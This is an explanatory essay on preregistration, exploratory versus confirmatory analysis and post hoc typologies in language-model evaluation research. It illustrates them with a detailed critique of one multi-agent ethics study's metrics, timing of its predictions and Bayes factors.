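# Preregistered Predictions and Post Hoc Typologies in AI Evaluation Research

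## Exploration, confirmation and preregistration in studies of AI models

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with a date, before anyone collects or sees the data. Medical researchers adopted it first, psychologists followed in the 2010s, and some researchers who study AI models now use it too. It lets readers distinguish predictions from explanations that the researchers devised after seeing the results.

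The difference between exploration and confirmation matters especially in one common kind of AI study. Researchers give several language models the same prompts, devise a metric for the replies, and then sort the models into a few named types. This typology is post hoc if the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. Post hoc types tend to fit the data they came from better than they fit new data. How far to believe them depends largely on what the researchers fixed in advance and what they found during the study.

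### What a behavioural evaluation consists of

In a behavioural evaluation, a researcher studies a language model roughly as a psychologist studies a participant. The researcher writes prompts, varies some part of them between conditions, collects the replies and turns them into numbers.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. To test a model for it, a researcher might ask whether a certain city has more or fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, then ask for an estimate of its population. In a second condition, the first question uses 900,000 instead. A model's output usually involves some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the researcher repeats each prompt many times. Each execution with one model under one condition is called a run. If the typical estimate is 300,000 after the low anchor and 620,000 after the high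 one, the estimates differ by 320,000 and the anchors by 800,000, which gives an anchoring index of 0.4. An index of zero would mean that the anchor made no difference. The researcher then repeats the test on other models and compares the scores.

Every step involved a choice about the city, the wording, the temperature, the models or how to handle refusals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty points at which a researcher's choices can influence the result of such an experiment. These choices are usually called researcher degrees of freedom, and most of them are defensible when taken one at a time.

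### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

An analysis is exploratory if the researcher chose its question, metric or categories after seeing the data. Such an analysis produces hypotheses. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis, and the researcher must fix the hypothesis, the data and the decision rule before anyone could know the results. In *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*, first published in 1956, the Dutch psychologist De Groot (2014) allowed statistical tests in exploratory work so long as researchers understood that the tests "do not have evidential impact". Wagenmakers and colleagues took up the argument in 2012 in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*. They complained that psychologists almost never committed to a method of analysis before seeing the data, and argued that the common statistical tests are valid only for analyses announced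 beforehand.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A researcher who announces an effect whenever p falls below 0.05 will be wrong in 5% of the cases where no effect exists. But that rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test on any dataset that might have turned up. When no effect exists, someone who runs *k* independent tests and reports any with p below 0.05 has a 1 − 0.95^*k* chance of a false alarm, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty.

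P-hacking is running several analyses and reporting the ones that reach significance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured its effect on false positives in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). As they recount in *Psychology's Renaissance* (2017), they simulated 15,000 studies comparing groups of 20 observations drawn from the same distribution, so every significant result was false. When a researcher could choose between two related outcome measures or their average, 9.5% of studies produced a significant result. They then let the researcher also collect ten more observations per group and test again, drop one of three conditions, and adjust for gender. None of these four choices looks much like fraud, but together they raised the rate to 60.7%.

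HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been formed beforehand. Someone who HARKs changes the hypothesis to fit the results, rather than adjusting the analysis until the results support the hypothesis, as a p-hacker does.

A researcher who runs only one test can still get an invalid p-value if the data influenced the choice of test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and *φ* for the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. In a preregistered test, *T*(*y*; *φ*), researchers fix these choices before they have the data. In fishing, they compute the test under many versions of *φ* and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead run one test, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), but choose it in light of the data,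 and would have chosen another equally reasonable test if the data had been different. These researchers remember running a single analysis and sincerely believe that their p-value is sound. It isn't, because the calculation assumes they would have run the same test on any other dataset.

Vaccaro shows how many defensible choices a researcher can have in an AI evaluation. The example is again anchoring, with nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. A researcher could defend any of the 2,430 resulting combinations in print. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. The usual human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report "consistent"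 human-like anchoring across all three, and appear to have done a robustness check. Another selection from the same results would support the conclusion that models do not anchor at all. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really anchor.

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A value of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as probable with the effect as without it. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor does not depend on what the researcher intended to do. But *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, which advocates the method, acknowledges that selective reporting and ad hoc removal of outliers distort Bayes factors as well as p-values. If a researcher computes twenty Bayes factors, the largest may well be 10 even when there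 is no effect, and a reader who sees only that one will take it for strong evidence.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration fixes *φ* in a record that others can check. The researcher typically fills in a form on a public site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, and the site timestamps it. The researcher then runs the study, follows the plan as closely as possible and reports any departures from it.

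In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before there are any results, and the journal commits to publishing the study however it turns out. This removes the journal's preference for positive findings, which ordinary preregistration leaves in place. People arguing about preregistration do not always say which of the two they mean, as *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language).

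Preregistration comes from clinical trials. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, and from July 2005 a group of leading medical journals refused to consider unregistered trials. Psychology took up the practice after a series of embarrassments, and Nelson and colleagues date the change to 2010–2012. In 2011 social psychology's most prestigious journal printed nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show that future events influence people in the present. Around the same time, Diederik Stapel confessed to fabricating data for decades, and another team failed to replicate a famous finding that reminders of old age make people walk more slowly. Then in 2015 a large collaboration published its attempts to repeat earlier psychology experiments. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the replications, and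 the effects in the replications were about half as large.

Preregistered studies since then have tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, according to the work Vaccaro cites. Less selective reporting would produce that pattern, but so might differences in which researchers preregister or what questions they choose.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration. Mathematically, this seems right, because a researcher who disclosed every analysis and corrected for their number would keep the error rate at 5% without a registry. In practice, though, readers can rarely tell what a researcher tried, and the researcher may not remember. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* argues that people often confuse stating a hypothesis beforehand with planning the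 analysis beforehand. A test is not confirmatory under the definition above if a researcher predicts that models anchor but chooses the prompts, the models and the index after seeing some replies.

### Why machine learning relied on held-out data

Machine learning had its own safeguard against researchers fooling themselves, and it worked well for most purposes. It guards against overfitting, in which a model matches the accidents of one dataset and does worse on the next. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Researchers divide their data into three parts. They fit candidate models to the training set, compare them on the validation set as often as they like, and measure the best one on the test set. They should use the test set only once, because adjusting the model after seeing the test score turns the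 test set into more training data.

In practice researchers do go back, often without meaning to. A test set also doesn't constrain how they define the problem. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts with close to 100% accuracy, mainly because so few posts do. When the task is to predict how many re-posts each post will get, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both versions would be tempted to publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

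A behavioural experiment on a language model often lacks even this protection because, as Vaccaro puts it, there is no test set to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation". In image classification, the images have correct labels, and researchers can withhold some of them for testing. An anchoring study has no such labels, since the anchoring index is itself the finding. The researcher also wrote the prompts for that study, and whoever revised them has already read the model's replies.

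The low cost of experiments on language models makes matters worse. The expense of human participants discourages a psychologist from trying fifty versions of an experiment, while fifty versions with a language model may take an afternoon. In 2023, Horton and colleagues, economists who use models as simulated people, doubted that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that researchers need the constraint because experiments are so cheap. That reply is persuasive but incomplete, since low cost also makes it easy to try many versions in private and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's proposed template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs.

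### How preregistration reached machine learning

The early efforts were trials and proposals. In 2020, after a small trial in computer vision, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted *The pre-registration experiment*, a workshop where reviewers judged papers that contained an experimental protocol and no results. A second, *The pre-registration workshop*, followed in 2021. The organisers complained that the field rewarded whoever beat the best previous score, so negative results went unpublished and other groups wasted time rediscovering them. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) observed that NLP researchers rarely discussed preregistration, and argued for registered reports.

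*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compared p-hacking to the way deep learning researchers search over hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, until they find a result they want. The paper also acknowledged a dispute over whether preregistration suits the development of new methods, which is mostly trial and error. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues tried a light version of preregistration with practising researchers and judged that several of them might have overstated their models' performance without it. *Position* (2024), a paper on rethinking empirical research in machine learning, argued more broadly that most such research is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory.

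By 2026 preregistered studies of language models were appearing regularly, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposed that researchers register tests for a model not yet released. Researchers use the term "preregistered" in different ways. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, has a plan on OSF that predates its main data collection, and a table that compares the registered test for each of its eight hypotheses with the test the researchers ran. The plan for the last study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) specifies even the graphics card and its driver. For *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the researchers registered after seeing one model's accuracy on two benchmarks, and disclosed this in the registration. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective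 truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" refers to time-stamped files in the project's own repository, with no outside registry.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports that its main preregistered prediction was not supported. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found replies bunched at the ends of their scales, added statistical tests that tolerate such data, and listed the change as a deviation from its registration. The registration for *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) sets out rival hypotheses about how models treat human motives and names the parts of the study that would be exploratory.

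### What a typology adds, and what exploration licenses

A metric gives each model a score, but a typology also makes the much larger claim that models fall into kinds. This implies that models of one kind resemble each other in ways that set them apart from the rest, and that the next model released will probably belong to one of the kinds already named. Scores can be accurate even if no kinds exist. For example, a researcher can divide a scale into four named types even when models are spread evenly along it.

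Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as "emotional" and "logical". They then placed each model in a space of six dimensions that earlier work had derived from people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The dimensions existed before the models rated themselves, but the description of the closed-source models as combinations of Hero, Angel, Traditionalist and Geek came from those self-ratings. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, went further and gave each of four models its own type.

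Such work is legitimate. Researchers cannot preregister a pattern they have never imagined, and a rule against unplanned analysis would prevent many of the field's better discoveries. Vaccaro proposes only that researchers label exploration as exploration. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states in a single sentence that the study was non-confirmatory and had no preregistered hypotheses, so readers know how to interpret the results.

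An exploratory typology can describe the tested models under the prompts used, and it can suggest a hypothesis about models the researchers have not yet tested. The data that suggested the types cannot also support the claim that language models come in four kinds. Using the data that way would be double dipping, because the researchers drew the types to fit them.

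## Sorting a study's claims by when they were fixed

Few papers are exploratory or confirmatory from beginning to end. Most mix the two, and abstracts rarely keep them apart, so a reader has to take the claims one at a time and compare dates:

1. Write out each claim as a separate sentence, naming the models and the data it covers.
2. Find out when the researchers fixed the hypothesis, the metric and the decision rule, meaning the result that would count for or against the hypothesis. Note whether an outside timestamp, a private file or only the researchers' word supports each date.
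3. Find out when they collected the data and when anyone first looked at them.
4. Label the claim confirmatory if all three choices came before anyone could know the results, and exploratory if even one came later. If the dates are missing or contradict each other, call the claim undetermined and give it no more weight than an exploratory one.

The date of data collection matters as well as the date of analysis, because once researchers have the data, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has looked at them. *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* asks whether any data have already been collected for the study, and discourages the answer "Yes".

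Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, shows why the claims need separate treatment. The abstract describes four preregistered studies of groups of language-model agents, some or all of which are instructed to behave ethically. But in the methods section, Fukui says that the first study was exploratory and was not registered. Fukui registered the second at 12:30 pm on 21 February 2026, 17 minutes before the second stage of data collection began.

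Even so, one of its registered hypotheses is only partly confirmatory. In the first stage, Fukui had noticed that the ethical instruction raised a score called the Dissociation Index more in the languages of countries where people accept unequal power. Fukui then registered the prediction that this correlation would exceed 0.3, and it was 0.474. But the calculation compares groups in which no agent had the instruction with groups in which some or all ten had it, and Fukui ran the groups with none and with all ten only in the first stage. The test therefore reused some of the data that had suggested the hypothesis. Fukui does advise readers to treat the correlation as a source of hypotheses.

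### The design and the metrics

Fukui's four-model study of ethical instructions, also from March 2026, uses the same kind of simulation. Ten copies of a model play characters shut in a residential facility. Over 15 turns the facility puts them under growing pressure, first to describe their sexual desires and later to expel someone into the freezing cold. The characters speak to the group and can write private monologues.

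Fukui compared four instruction formats. In the control condition, agents learned only that they were members of a group. A "minimal norm" gave them four rules, such as not pressuring other members. A "reasoned norm" gave similar guidance with a reason for each point, and a "virtue" instruction described the agent as a thoughtful, empathetic person with good judgment. Every agent, including those in the control condition, also received a safety prompt that forbade sexually explicit content and coercion, so the study has no condition without ethical instructions.

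The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each ran in Japanese and English. The four-model comparison uses 564 of the more than 600 simulations: 204 with Llama and 120 with each of the others.

To describe how the models handled the pressure, Fukui devised three metrics:

- **Deliberation Depth (DD)** counts words and phrases that suggest weighing things up, in both speech and monologue. Some are conditional ("assuming that"), some take another's perspective ("they might feel") and some raise alternatives ("another option"). In one of Fukui's examples, a Llama agent finds the sexual talk uncomfortable but says it will comply, and scores a point for the word "but".
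- **Value Consistency Across Dilemmas (VCAD)** runs from 0 to 1. Fukui classifies an agent's response at each high-pressure turn by its main value, such as protecting autonomy or complying with authority, and then takes the share of pairs of turns that match. If three responses out of four protect autonomy and one complies, three of the six pairs match and VCAD is 0.5.
- **The Other-Recognition Index (ORI)** counts the times agents name one another or refer to each other's circumstances or earlier statements.

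From these scores Fukui drew four types, one for each model. The table gives the averages for Japanese first and English second.

| Type | Model | DD | VCAD | ORI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Filter | GPT-4o mini | 7.9 / 4.0 | 0.235 / 0.300 | 54.0 / 54.0 |
| Defensive Repetition | Llama 3.3 70B | 9.4 / 9.2 | 0.411 / 0.386 | 9.6 / 71.8 |
| Critical Internalization | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 40.2 / 39.2 | 0.265 / 0.365 | 114.9 / 122.6 |
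| Principled Consistency | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3 / 43.7 | 0.384 / 0.398 | 285.7 / 265.3 |

The transcripts give vivid examples of the types. When the facility demanded sexual disclosures, GPT-4o mini's agents kept discussing art supplies, in one run for all 15 turns.

### Labelling the typology

Fukui says that the metrics and the types were "developed inductively from the data", so both are exploratory. Fukui also registered no hypotheses about these metrics, so no preregistered cutoff separates moderate scores from high ones. In English, Qwen's VCAD of 0.365 counts as moderate and Llama's 0.386 as high.

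The types have a precedent in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, where Fukui sorted Llama, GPT-4o mini and Qwen into three profiles using other runs of the same scenario. GPT-4o mini wrote almost no monologue and almost never refused, Llama complied with visible discomfort, and Qwen wrote at great length. The differences appeared in both sets of runs, which is some evidence that they are stable for these three models.

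The interpretation was less stable. Fukui first took Qwen's long monologues as a sign of "verbose non-functional processing" and compared the model to a patient who talks fluently about feelings without changing. In the four-model study, Fukui interpreted similar output as deep deliberation and called the type Critical Internalization. Fukui had also left Claude out of the earlier comparison because it had helped with the analysis and writing, but the later study includes a Claude model and assigns it the most flattering of the four types.

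Fukui's central claim is that the instruction format makes no difference to the Dissociation Index in models with low DD but matters a good deal in models with high DD. This claim depends on DD, so it too is exploratory. It also fits poorly with the study's own tests, in which the format had a clear effect only for Llama in Japanese, even though Llama has low DD. Fukui supports the claim with Llama's English scores, which barely changed.

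Another headline claim is that models can echo the vocabulary of an ethical instruction without deliberating any more deeply. Fukui found no significant correlation between echoing and DD, VCAD or ORI across 24 combinations of model, format and language. The largest of the three correlations was 0.256, which with 24 data points is compatible with a true correlation of 0.6. Fukui acknowledges the limited statistical power.

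### The 24 tests labelled confirmatory

The Dissociation Index was older than the four-model study, so Fukui could fix it in advance. It combines three measures, each expressed as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

DI = *z*(monologue) + *z*(protective language) − *z*(sexual language)

Fukui interprets a high index score as a sign that agents voice the right principles while retreating into private thought. The three hypotheses were that the minimal norm would raise the index above the control condition, the reasoned norm would lower it relative to the minimal norm, and the virtue instruction would raise it above the control. Testing each hypothesis on four models in two languages makes 24 tests.

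All three hypotheses held for Llama in Japanese, with differences of 0.80, −0.68 and 0.63 standard deviations. Fukui calls this a full replication but also says that the hypotheses came from earlier Llama results and that the Llama data came from that earlier work. If both statements refer to the same runs, the tests could hardly have failed. A registration on OSF would not change this, because Fukui would have seen the results before registering hypotheses based on them.

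The earlier results are hard to trace. Fukui cites *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* for them, but the four studies Fukui reports there vary the share of agents with the safety prompt, the language, the model, and an added instruction to address people by name. None compares minimal, reasoned and virtue instructions, so hypotheses about reasons or virtue could not have come from these studies. The four-model paper describes a second batch of Llama runs, but these used only the virtue instruction and two variants of it, so they cannot retest any of the three hypotheses. Unless a separate set of Llama runs turns up, the Llama tests are best treated as exploratory. The same goes for the three English tests, which were all inconclusive.

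That leaves 18 tests on GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Sonnet, for which Fukui collected new data. These are the study's real confirmatory tests, provided that Fukui registered the hypotheses before running the simulations. Fukui classifies one result as "replicated", four as "reversed" and 13 as "inconclusive", and concludes that the Llama pattern is specific to Llama. That is a fair conclusion, but one could also conclude that the pattern has so far appeared only in the data that suggested it.

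Six of the 18 tests have a further weakness because they use the Dissociation Index. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui had called this index invalid for comparing models because GPT-4o mini wrote monologues in only 0.8% of its utterances, against 5.9% for Llama and 20.5% for Qwen. With so little monologue, one of the index's three parts carries almost no information. Fixing a metric early prevents a researcher from fitting it to the results, but doesn't make it a good metric.

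### The Bayes factors

Fukui appears to classify a result as replicated or reversed when its Bayes factor exceeds 3. All 24 Bayes factors exceed 1, so every test favors an effect. The reported Bayes factor is 1.4 even for Llama in English, where the virtue and control conditions differ by 0.00 standard deviations.

That figure cannot be right. If two groups have the same average, the data are more likely under the hypothesis of no difference than under any particular difference. The Bayes factor for a difference must then be below 1, whatever effects the researcher had expected.

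A default test shows how far off the figures are. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui specifies the usual Bayesian *t*-test, which spreads its expectations about the size of the effect over a bell-like curve with heavy tails (a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.707). When two groups of *n* runs have identical averages, its Bayes factor is

BF = 2 · e^(*a*²/2) · Q(*a*), where *a* = 0.707 × √(*n*/2)

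and Q(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *a*. With 25 runs per group, roughly the number for Llama, *a* is 2.5 and the Bayes factor is 0.28. With 15 runs per group, as for the other models, it is 0.34.

For the three Llama tests in Japanese, the default test gives Bayes factors of roughly 7, 3 and 2, where Fukui reports 44, 16 and 12. The default test's values are all below 10, Fukui's threshold for strong evidence. Among the 18 tests on new data, the largest difference was 0.56 standard deviations, which gives a Bayes factor of about 0.9. All 18 would therefore be below 1 and favor no difference, though mostly weakly. The single "replicated" result, for Sonnet in Japanese, would be about 0.6.

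The *p*-values support this reading. After Fukui's correction for multiple tests, the three Llama results in Japanese stay below 0.05, while the smallest *p*-value among the 18 new tests is 0.379. So the four "reversed" results are no better established than the "replicated" one, and all 18 are best counted as inconclusive.

The Bayes factors in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* seem to have the same fault, since Fukui reports 1.8 for a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations. There the fault affected the registered decision rule for a hypothesis that two conditions would be about equal. The rule required the data to be at least three times as probable under no difference as under a difference, and a Bayes factor that never drops below 1 cannot meet that requirement. The correct default test could not have met it either with 15 runs per condition, because even a difference of exactly zero would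 have produced a ratio of only 2.9.

### When Fukui recorded the 12 predictions

Apart from the three hypotheses, Fukui listed 12 directional predictions, for example that GPT-4o mini would have the lowest DD. Eight came true. In the main text, Fukui dates the list to before data collection. In Appendix E, Fukui says it was part of an internal analysis roadmap and dates it to 7 March 2026, before the analysis of the models' profiles. The appendix nevertheless has "Pre-registered Predictions" in its title.

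The difference between the two accounts matters because someone who has collected transcripts can read them long before analysing them. The main text's account is almost certainly wrong for Llama. Fukui collected the two batches of Llama runs months apart and posted the paper in March 2026, so the first batch must have existed well before the 7th.

For the other three models, the main text could be right only if Fukui ran 360 simulations, analysed them, wrote the paper, got comments on a draft from two reviewers and posted the result, all in the last 24 days of March. This is possible, because software does most of the work in such a study, but the appendix's account seems more likely.

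Neither account explains how the predictions could have been blind to the data. Ten of the 12 mention DD, VCAD or ORI, such as the prediction that Llama will have the highest VCAD, so they must have been written after those metrics were defined. Since Fukui says that the metrics came from the data, some of the data must have come before those ten predictions.

Fukui may have devised the metrics while reading Llama transcripts, written the predictions, and only then looked at the other models. If so, only the predictions about GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Sonnet were blind. Or Fukui may have read transcripts from all four models, built metrics to capture the differences, and then guessed the scores. In that case, the predictions would mainly test whether the keyword counts agreed with Fukui's impressions. A dated copy of the roadmap and the dates of the simulation logs would probably show which happened.

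Fukui also knew three of the four models from the earlier simulations. Basing predictions on earlier data is fine as long as the test uses new data.

### The labels

Readers can sort these claims only because Fukui disclosed so much. Fukui calls the study exploratory, describes the typology as a framework for generating hypotheses, and warns that the keyword metrics are coarse. The paper reports all 24 tests, including the reversed results, and lists the failed predictions beside the successful ones. Much of the case against the stronger claims comes from figures that Fukui could have left out.

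| Claim | When Fukui fixed the hypothesis, metric and rule | Data | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four models represent four types of ethical processing | After seeing the data | All four models | Exploratory |
| Instruction format matters only in models with high DD | After seeing the data | All four models | Exploratory |
| Echoing an instruction's vocabulary is unrelated to DD, VCAD and ORI | Metrics devised from the data | All four models | Exploratory |
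| The three hypotheses hold for Llama in Japanese | After earlier Llama results | Llama runs from the earlier work | Exploratory, though Fukui calls it confirmatory |
| The three hypotheses hold for Llama in English | After earlier Llama results | Llama runs from the earlier work | Exploratory, and inconclusive |
| The three hypotheses hold for GPT-4o mini, Qwen and Sonnet | Hypotheses registered on OSF | New runs | Confirmatory if the registration came before the runs; not supported |
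| The 12 directional predictions | 7 March 2026, in a private file | Llama runs already collected; the others uncertain | Undetermined |

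## Why metrics and types fit the data they were built from

Someone who builds a typology from existing results has to choose what to measure, where to divide high scores from low ones, how many types to have and what to call them. They often test the differences statistically only after making these choices. Each choice can reflect chance patterns in the data as well as lasting differences between models. The chance patterns won't repeat, so even when the researcher is careful and honest, the types usually look more distinct in the original data than in data collected later.

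### Choosing the metric

Suppose a researcher has read transcripts from four models, thinks model A is the most thoughtful, and looks for a way to measure thoughtfulness. A metric that has nothing to do with thoughtfulness has a one in four chance of ranking A first. If the researcher tries ten such metrics, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one ranks A first is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. That metric will seem to confirm the impression, and the researcher can easily dismiss the others as poor measures.

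Statisticians call a version of this problem the winner's curse, in which the candidate with the highest score has probably had some luck. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated it with 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. When the candidates did not really differ, the top scorer's interval contained its true value in less than 1% of the simulated datasets.

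One metric usually comes in several versions, so the researcher doesn't need ten metrics. Fukui's scores for deliberation (DD) and other-recognition (ORI) are keyword counts. Both tend to rise with the length of the output, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's agents averaged 112,072 characters each in English, compared with 45,068 for Qwen's. In an appendix, Fukui divides the counts by length for the three models whose logs make this possible. The table gives Japanese first and English second.

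| Model | DD per 1,000 characters | ORI per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 / 0.09 | 3.25 / 1.21 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 1.77 / 0.87 | 5.05 / 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 / 0.39 | 6.10 / 2.37 |

Sonnet has a slightly higher DD than Qwen in the raw counts, but per 1,000 characters Qwen's DD is about twice Sonnet's in both languages. Fukui concludes that GPT-4o mini's DD stays an order of magnitude below the other two, but in Japanese it is only a factor of two below Sonnet's.

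Sonnet's score is now closer to GPT-4o mini's than to Qwen's. A researcher who started with this version and split the models at the widest gap would have put Sonnet among the models that deliberate little, while one who compared ratios instead of differences would have kept it with Qwen. It isn't obvious which version is best, since a long reply that raises many considerations may be more deliberate or just longer.

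### Drawing the lines and counting the types

On VCAD, the consistency score, Fukui's types require Llama and Sonnet to be high, Qwen moderate and GPT-4o mini low. The English averages are 0.300 for GPT-4o mini, 0.365 for Qwen, 0.386 for Llama and 0.398 for Sonnet. The cutoff between moderate and high therefore has to fall between 0.365 and 0.386, or between 0.365 and 0.384 if the same cutoff is to work in Japanese too. Someone who had not seen the scores would have been unlikely to choose a cutoff in that range.

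The widest gap in the English scores is between GPT-4o mini and Qwen. If a researcher had used only two levels and divided the models there, Qwen's consistency would have counted as high, Qwen and Sonnet would have had the same profile, and there would have been three types in English. Fukui avoids this by giving VCAD a middle level, which DD and ORI don't have in the typology. Fukui also calls GPT-4o mini's ORI of 54.0 and Llama's English score of 71.8 moderate when describing the scores but low when defining the types.

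Adding types always improves the fit. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no clusters, and the range is divided into *k* equal bands, the variance within each band is 1/*k*² of the total. Two types therefore account for 75% of the variation, three for 89% and four for 94%. When there are as many types as models, as with Fukui's four types for four models, the fit is perfect because each model's score is its type's average.

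### Naming the types

Naming a pattern of scores after a human trait can turn it into a claim about character. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns of the jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. Lin recommends that researchers name what they measured. They would say that a model that organises its replies well has a "response-organization tendency", and would use "conscientiousness" only after showing that the measure works the same way in models and people.

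Under that rule, Principled Consistency would become something like "many weighing words, fairly stable values, frequent mention of others". This label would be harder to remember, but it wouldn't lead readers to expect the model to stand by its principles in a different setting.

A type's name can also lead a researcher to count evidence that the metrics don't measure. Fukui discusses a Llama transcript in which several agents voice discomfort and then give in at the same turn, and describes the uniformity of their responses as the defining feature of Defensive Repetition. But VCAD compares the same agent at different turns, so ten agents could respond alike at every turn and still have low VCAD if they all changed their minds together.

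### Double dipping

Double dipping means using the same data to form a hypothesis or a grouping and then to test it. Statisticians have complained about it since at least the 1940s, and in 1992 Leo Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community", as Neufeld and colleagues recount.

A small example shows how badly it can mislead. Draw 100 values from a single normal distribution, so that there are no groups to find. Split them at the median into a low half and a high half, and run a *t*-test on the difference. Measured in standard deviations of the original distribution:

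1. The high half averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, above the overall mean. The low half averages the same amount below it, so the halves differ by about 1.6.
2. The values within each half have a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π), or about 0.60.
3. With 50 values in each half, the standard error of the difference is 0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or about 0.12.
4. The *t* statistic is 1.6/0.12, or about 13.

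A *t* of 2 is usually enough for significance. A *t* of 13 corresponds to a p-value below 10^−20, even though the researcher created the only difference between the halves by sorting them. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because *t* grows with the square root of the sample size and reaches about 42 with 1,000 values. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) reports the same pattern for a more elaborate method. In its simulations, a test that took the estimated groups as given rejected a true hypothesis of no difference 82% to 100% of the time, and did so more often as the data grew.

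Clustering algorithms can also produce groups that look distinct when no real groups exist. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) used an algorithm to divide 100 points of pure noise into three clusters, and a standard test for differences between the clusters then produced far too many small p-values. Fresh data alone would not fix this. If a researcher splits 100 new values at the median of the old data and compares the two groups, *t* is again about 13, because the new values still determine which group they join.

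The damage is smaller when the real groups are more distinct. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, 90% intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true difference only 37% of the time when there were no real groups. That rose to 86% with moderately distinct groups and 91% with very distinct ones, because the algorithm then found nearly the same groups regardless of the noise.

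Comparing two named models is not double dipping in this sense, because Fukui knew which runs came from Qwen and which from Llama before scoring any of them. It becomes double dipping when a researcher sorts the models into high and low types by their scores and then treats the gap between the types as a discovery. If four models' scores are drawn from one normal distribution and split at the median, the means of the two groups will differ by about 1.3 standard deviations on average.

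### Four models in four quadrants

Splitting each of two metrics into high and low at its median creates four quadrants. If the metrics are unrelated, four models will land one in each quadrant two-thirds of the time, so this result is not striking.

Suppose a researcher splits four models at the median on each of two unrelated metrics. Models A and B score high on the first metric, and C and D score low. Two of the four must score high on the second metric, and all six possible pairs are equally likely. The pairs AB and CD put two models in each of two quadrants. The other four pairs (AC, AD, BC and BD) put one model in every quadrant. So four "types" appear two times in three by chance.

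In the remaining third of cases, the researcher could still report a finding. With AB, it would be that deliberation and consistency go together, and with CD, that models trade one for the other. Adding a third unrelated metric would split both of the leftover pairs two times in three, which raises the total chance of four distinct profiles to 2/3 + (1/3 × 2/3), or 8/9.

Fukui's results have this form. In both languages, Qwen and Sonnet are in the upper half on DD, and Llama and Sonnet are in the upper half on VCAD, which puts one model in each quadrant. The agreement between Japanese and English suggests that the rankings of these four models are fairly stable, but it doesn't make four types less likely to arise by chance, because both sets of scores come from the same four models.

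### Counting models instead of runs

The study has more than 600 runs but only four models. That many runs is a large sample for some purposes, such as estimating Sonnet's average English DD. The average is 43.7 with a standard error of about 1.8, so another 60 runs would probably give a similar result. Running Sonnet 6,000 times would make the estimate much more precise, but it wouldn't increase the number of models in the study.

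The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent case. For a claim about kinds of models, it is the model. Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. The same mistake is easy to make with language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that all the replies from one model version come from the same parameters and training history, so they are not like replies from different people.

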